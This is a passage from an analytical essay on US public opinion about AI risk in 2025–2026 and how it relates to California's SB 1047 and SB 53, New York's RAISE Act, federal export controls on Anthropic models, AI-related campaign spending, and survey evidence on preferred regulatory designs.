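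Polls gave more consistent results when they asked about the pace of AI development and its regulation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults interviewed in late September thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, found that 66 per cent favoured more regulation, including 61 per cent of Republicans. Overall support had risen six points since December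 2025.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent of respondents wanted companies to slow down their development of powerful AI systems, while 30 per cent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported more support for slowing development than for stopping it.

Much of this worry predates 2026. Reuters/Ipsos found that 68 per cent of Americans were worried about increased use of AI in 2023 and 73 per cent in June 2026 (Lange and Rozen, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*, 2026). In August 2025, 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences that people could not control (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). The clearest jump came in the year to March 2026, when the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to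 55 per cent (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In September it was 53 per cent, even though widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents had just appeared.

Liberals account for most of the change in fear of extinction. Between 2023 and recent polling, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a September poll. The parties are further apart than they were, but most Republicans also want more rules, so AI has not yet become the kind of dispute between camps that Kasperson and colleagues described.

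### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

How much people worry about AI is a poor guide to how important they think it is compared with other issues. When pollsters ask people to choose between issues, relatively few choose AI, though the share depends on how many issues they can pick. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to name the biggest issue facing the country and then the second biggest.

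| Poll | Choices allowed | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | One | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Two | 4% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Two | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Five | 21% |

In the Echelon poll, 46 per cent of respondents put the cost of living first or second. AI came last of 13 issues in a survey of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That survey was conducted for a new group started by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety, so its sponsor had no reason to want this result.

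Jain's figures show that fear of extinction is only weakly connected to political priorities. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely. A quarter of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. Those 2 per cent are roughly a third of the voters who gave AI high priority, so these voters were not much more likely than voters overall to expect extinction. The comparison is rough because of rounding, but it suggests that most people who care a great deal about AI as an issue are concerned about something else, such as jobs or data centres.

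People say they are afraid when asked but give priority to something else, which is close to what Wiener's account of neglected catastrophes predicts. Distrust may also contribute. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and voters who trust neither have little reason to choose between them on that issue.

AI rose quickly as a public priority in 2026, though from a low base. Navigator Research asked people to pick five priorities for the president and Congress. The share choosing AI was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation at 61 per cent. Over those ten months, the share choosing AI tripled, while support for regulation rose by six points.

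In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the November midterm elections. They were largely right about the country as a whole. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

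AI mattered more locally, mainly because of data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after nicknaming her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) also writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. A data centre can raise electricity bills and spoil a view, so people may vote against one without fearing that AI will cause extinction. The results are therefore better evidence of anger at the industry than of demand for laws on catastrophic AI risk.

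### California's veto and the laws that followed

The first serious attempt to regulate frontier AI by law failed in California two years earlier, when AI was even less of a priority for voters. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same computing threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

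Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and more than 120 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it. One of them was Jane Fonda, who starred in *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about an accident at a nuclear plant. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could both cite polls. A survey for one of the bill's sponsors found that 78 per cent of American voters supported it. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce found that only 28 per cent of voters did, after telling them that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Few people had firm views on the bill, so their answers depended largely on how it was described to them.

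Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

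New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Bores had co-written. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, then signed it that December.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
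|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

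The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom a fine of $1 million is small. A company writes its own safety plan and breaks the law mainly by failing to publish it, follow it or tell the truth about it. SB 53 therefore gives the public and the courts a published plan to judge the company against, but the state does not decide what counts as safe.

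Both governors signed before the rise in AI's importance to voters that Navigator measured in 2026. A frontier AI law can evidently pass when few voters consider AI a priority, provided that it places little burden on companies and experts have done the preparatory work. The vetoed bill had more public support than opposition in most polls, but its stricter requirements still failed to become law.

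### What Washington did in 2026

The federal government changed policy more abruptly. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice, whatever the order called it. Companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request after seeing a rival lose its best models for 19 days.

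The government has published little about this system, and *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests a model has to pass or whether officials treat all companies alike.

Trump meanwhile continued to play down the danger in public, calling warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House and afterwards announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. He also objected to slowing development for fear that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the terms of the 1988 framework, he was attenuating the risk signal while his own officials acted on it.

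By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer called the strongest AI bills yet. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
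- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican backer.

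The new proposals go at least as far as the licensing outline that Congress did not enact in 2023, but the president resists slowing AI down. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which makes hearings and votes more likely, but the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### What the order of events can show

This shift has four plausible explanations: public fear, security officials' reaction to what AI could do to computer systems, warnings from the companies, and competition between the parties. The dates help distinguish between them.

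| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% of Americans name AI among five priorities |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeds in a simulated network attack |
| May 2026 | 77% of voters call federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent |
| June 2026 | Executive order, and export controls on Anthropic |
| August 2026 | 11% name AI among five priorities |
| September 2026 | Prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, and 16% name AI |
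| October 2026 | 21% name AI |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress |
| By 4 December 2026 | Three proposals in Congress |

Most of the rise in salience came after August, so it cannot have caused what the government did in June. Public worry is a weaker explanation for the timing than it looks, because it was already high in 2023 and 2025 without producing such measures. It may still have helped, since the May figure from *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) gave an official who wanted to act in June reason to think voters would approve.

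The argument that security officials drove the American measures rests on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. In April it became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses for tests. The American measures followed about two months later. They appear to be the work of people worried about security, because they relied on early access for government and on export controls, and did nothing about jobs, bias or children, the subjects that usually move voters.

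That is the best explanation for June, but it is an inference from timing and content. Researchers trying to trace Reagan's directive on computer security to *WarGames* had an account of who asked what at which meeting, but no comparable account of the June decisions is public. Other motives are possible, including friction between the administration and Anthropic, which was funding the administration's political opponents on AI regulation.

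Company warnings are hard to separate from the security explanation, because officials learned about Mythos partly from the company that made it. Warnings alone had not been enough to get Congress to act in 2023. The 2026 warning differed because outsiders could test it, unlike a prediction of extinction. Britain's institute could run the model against a network and see whether it got in. In the terms of the 1988 framework, Mythos provided a risk event, which fear of AI had lacked since 2014.

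The later warnings match the shift in public opinion better than the earlier ones. By October, Ortutay and Sanders reported, even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and the share of people who considered AI a priority had nearly doubled since August. But news coverage of the models, popular videos, the data centre disputes and an approaching election could also have caused this shift.

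Party competition explains the proposals in Congress better than it explains the action in June by a Republican president, which ran contrary to his own public statements. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and it is their party's supporters who have grown more afraid. Either party could also still win voters' trust on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more. A politician who sees that opportunity has a motive to act on it whether or not she fears AI herself.

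The timing of events rules out some claims, such as that the autumn alarm led to the summer order. It cannot show what would have happened without Mythos, or how much each of the causes present by December contributed. The strongest evidence would be internal records of who asked for the export controls and internal drafts showing when each bill's provisions first appeared.

### Money spent on the elections

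The AI industry tried to influence the same politicians through campaign spending. Its largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in contributions, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

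A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu notes that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They differ most over whether federal rules should replace state rules.

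Groups of this kind spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to the tally Stan cites. More than a quarter of that seems to have been spent on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a simple vote against regulation.

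The general election was also inconclusive. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican in South Carolina, and Public First called the night a crushing blow to the industry's efforts. But most Republicans backed by either network lost. If those funded by the pro-safeguards side did no better, their party probably mattered more than their views on AI. Leading the Future also spent much of its money on safe seats, where wins prove little.

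Political spending can discourage regulation even when it doesn't change election results. A state legislator who hears that $8.1 million was spent to defeat the co-author of an AI law may decide to write bills on other subjects. Some legislators have resisted this pressure. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House pressed to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked the industry's political money during his campaign and won a seat in the state senate.

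Delaying legislation costs less than getting a preferred law passed. Fortune (2026) points out that a slow Congress suits Leading the Future, which needs only that no bill passes, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First. Delay is easier when voters give an issue low priority. In research among more than 6,000 people, cited in the same article, AI had risen more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. An unpopular industry can often wait for public attention to move on, as Downs's cycle predicts.

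Supporters of state laws face a more direct threat from federal override. The Senate rejected a moratorium in 2025, but Trump's order that December renewed the effort through the courts. A federal law could achieve more than lawsuits, because it could cancel California's and New York's rules at once. Advocates of override make a serious argument that a company cannot easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state's rules might end up applying to everybody. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because Hochul deliberately made the duties in New York's RAISE Act resemble those in California's SB 53. Supporters of state laws also reply that override without strong federal rules would leave nothing in place of the laws it removed.

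### Whether alarm produces bad rules

Opponents of frontier AI laws also argue, as Breyer did about other risks in the 1990s, that frightened people write bad laws. They add that AI changes too fast for hastily drafted laws.

A law with a fixed computing threshold can fail to cover capable models as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations by using an eighth as many, and a law that applies only above 10²⁶ would not cover the new model. Newsom raised a version of this objection to SB 1047. A fixed threshold can also cover models that have become ordinary.

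Supporters reply that the laws that passed were not rushed. SB 53 was signed nearly 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and its final version followed a report co-led by one of SB 1047's critics. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. The requirements that survived are mild, and several large developers were already publishing safety plans. If these laws have a flaw, it is more likely that they require too little.

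They also argue that the risk of lawmaking in a panic is a reason to act early. A government that passes nothing while it is calm will legislate after a disaster, when people are far more frightened and less willing to consider costs. The rules that followed Three Mile Island might have been cheaper to introduce before the accident, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to write rules. This is a strong argument against waiting, but it does not show that any particular bill is well designed, and a rule that gives false reassurance could make a disaster more likely.

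The action against Anthropic fits the critics' description better than either state law does. Officials forced two products off the market, reversed the decision within three weeks and have not published the standard they applied. But the alarm seems to have started among specialists inside government, the people Breyer hoped to insulate from an excitable public. Secrecy and haste are dangerous whether the fear starts with the public or with specialists. A law passed openly, with published tests and a right of appeal, would address both dangers better than leaving such decisions to officials' discretion.

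### The rules people choose

Most polls ask whether people want more regulation, which is an easy question because people can agree without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who picked the better proposal in each pair. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features were combined at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

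Safety had by far the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular designs scored above the middle of a seven-point scale, so most people preferred even a less popular rule to no rule.

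Americans were among the most inclined towards safety, and they preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the lean towards safety was too small to rule out chance. Left or right ideology made no difference to the designs people chose, which suggests that the partisan gap in fear has not yet led to disagreement about the rules.

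People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. This is consistent with fear widening support for strict rules, but the study measured both at the same time, and people who already distrust industry may report more risk. The survey took place before Mythos and before AI rose up the list of priorities, so the 2026 alarm did not cause this preference for safety.

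The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, not frontier models, and were described without any drawbacks. Someone who picks safety in a survey may object if it makes a useful tool more expensive or delays its release. The Quinnipiac poll came a little closer to presenting that trade-off. In it, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

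Independence seems to matter more to people than government control. When Navigator Research let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 per cent chose AI companies. Judged by these answers, the laws that have passed look weakest where they let companies write their own safety plans and require no outside audit. SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year.
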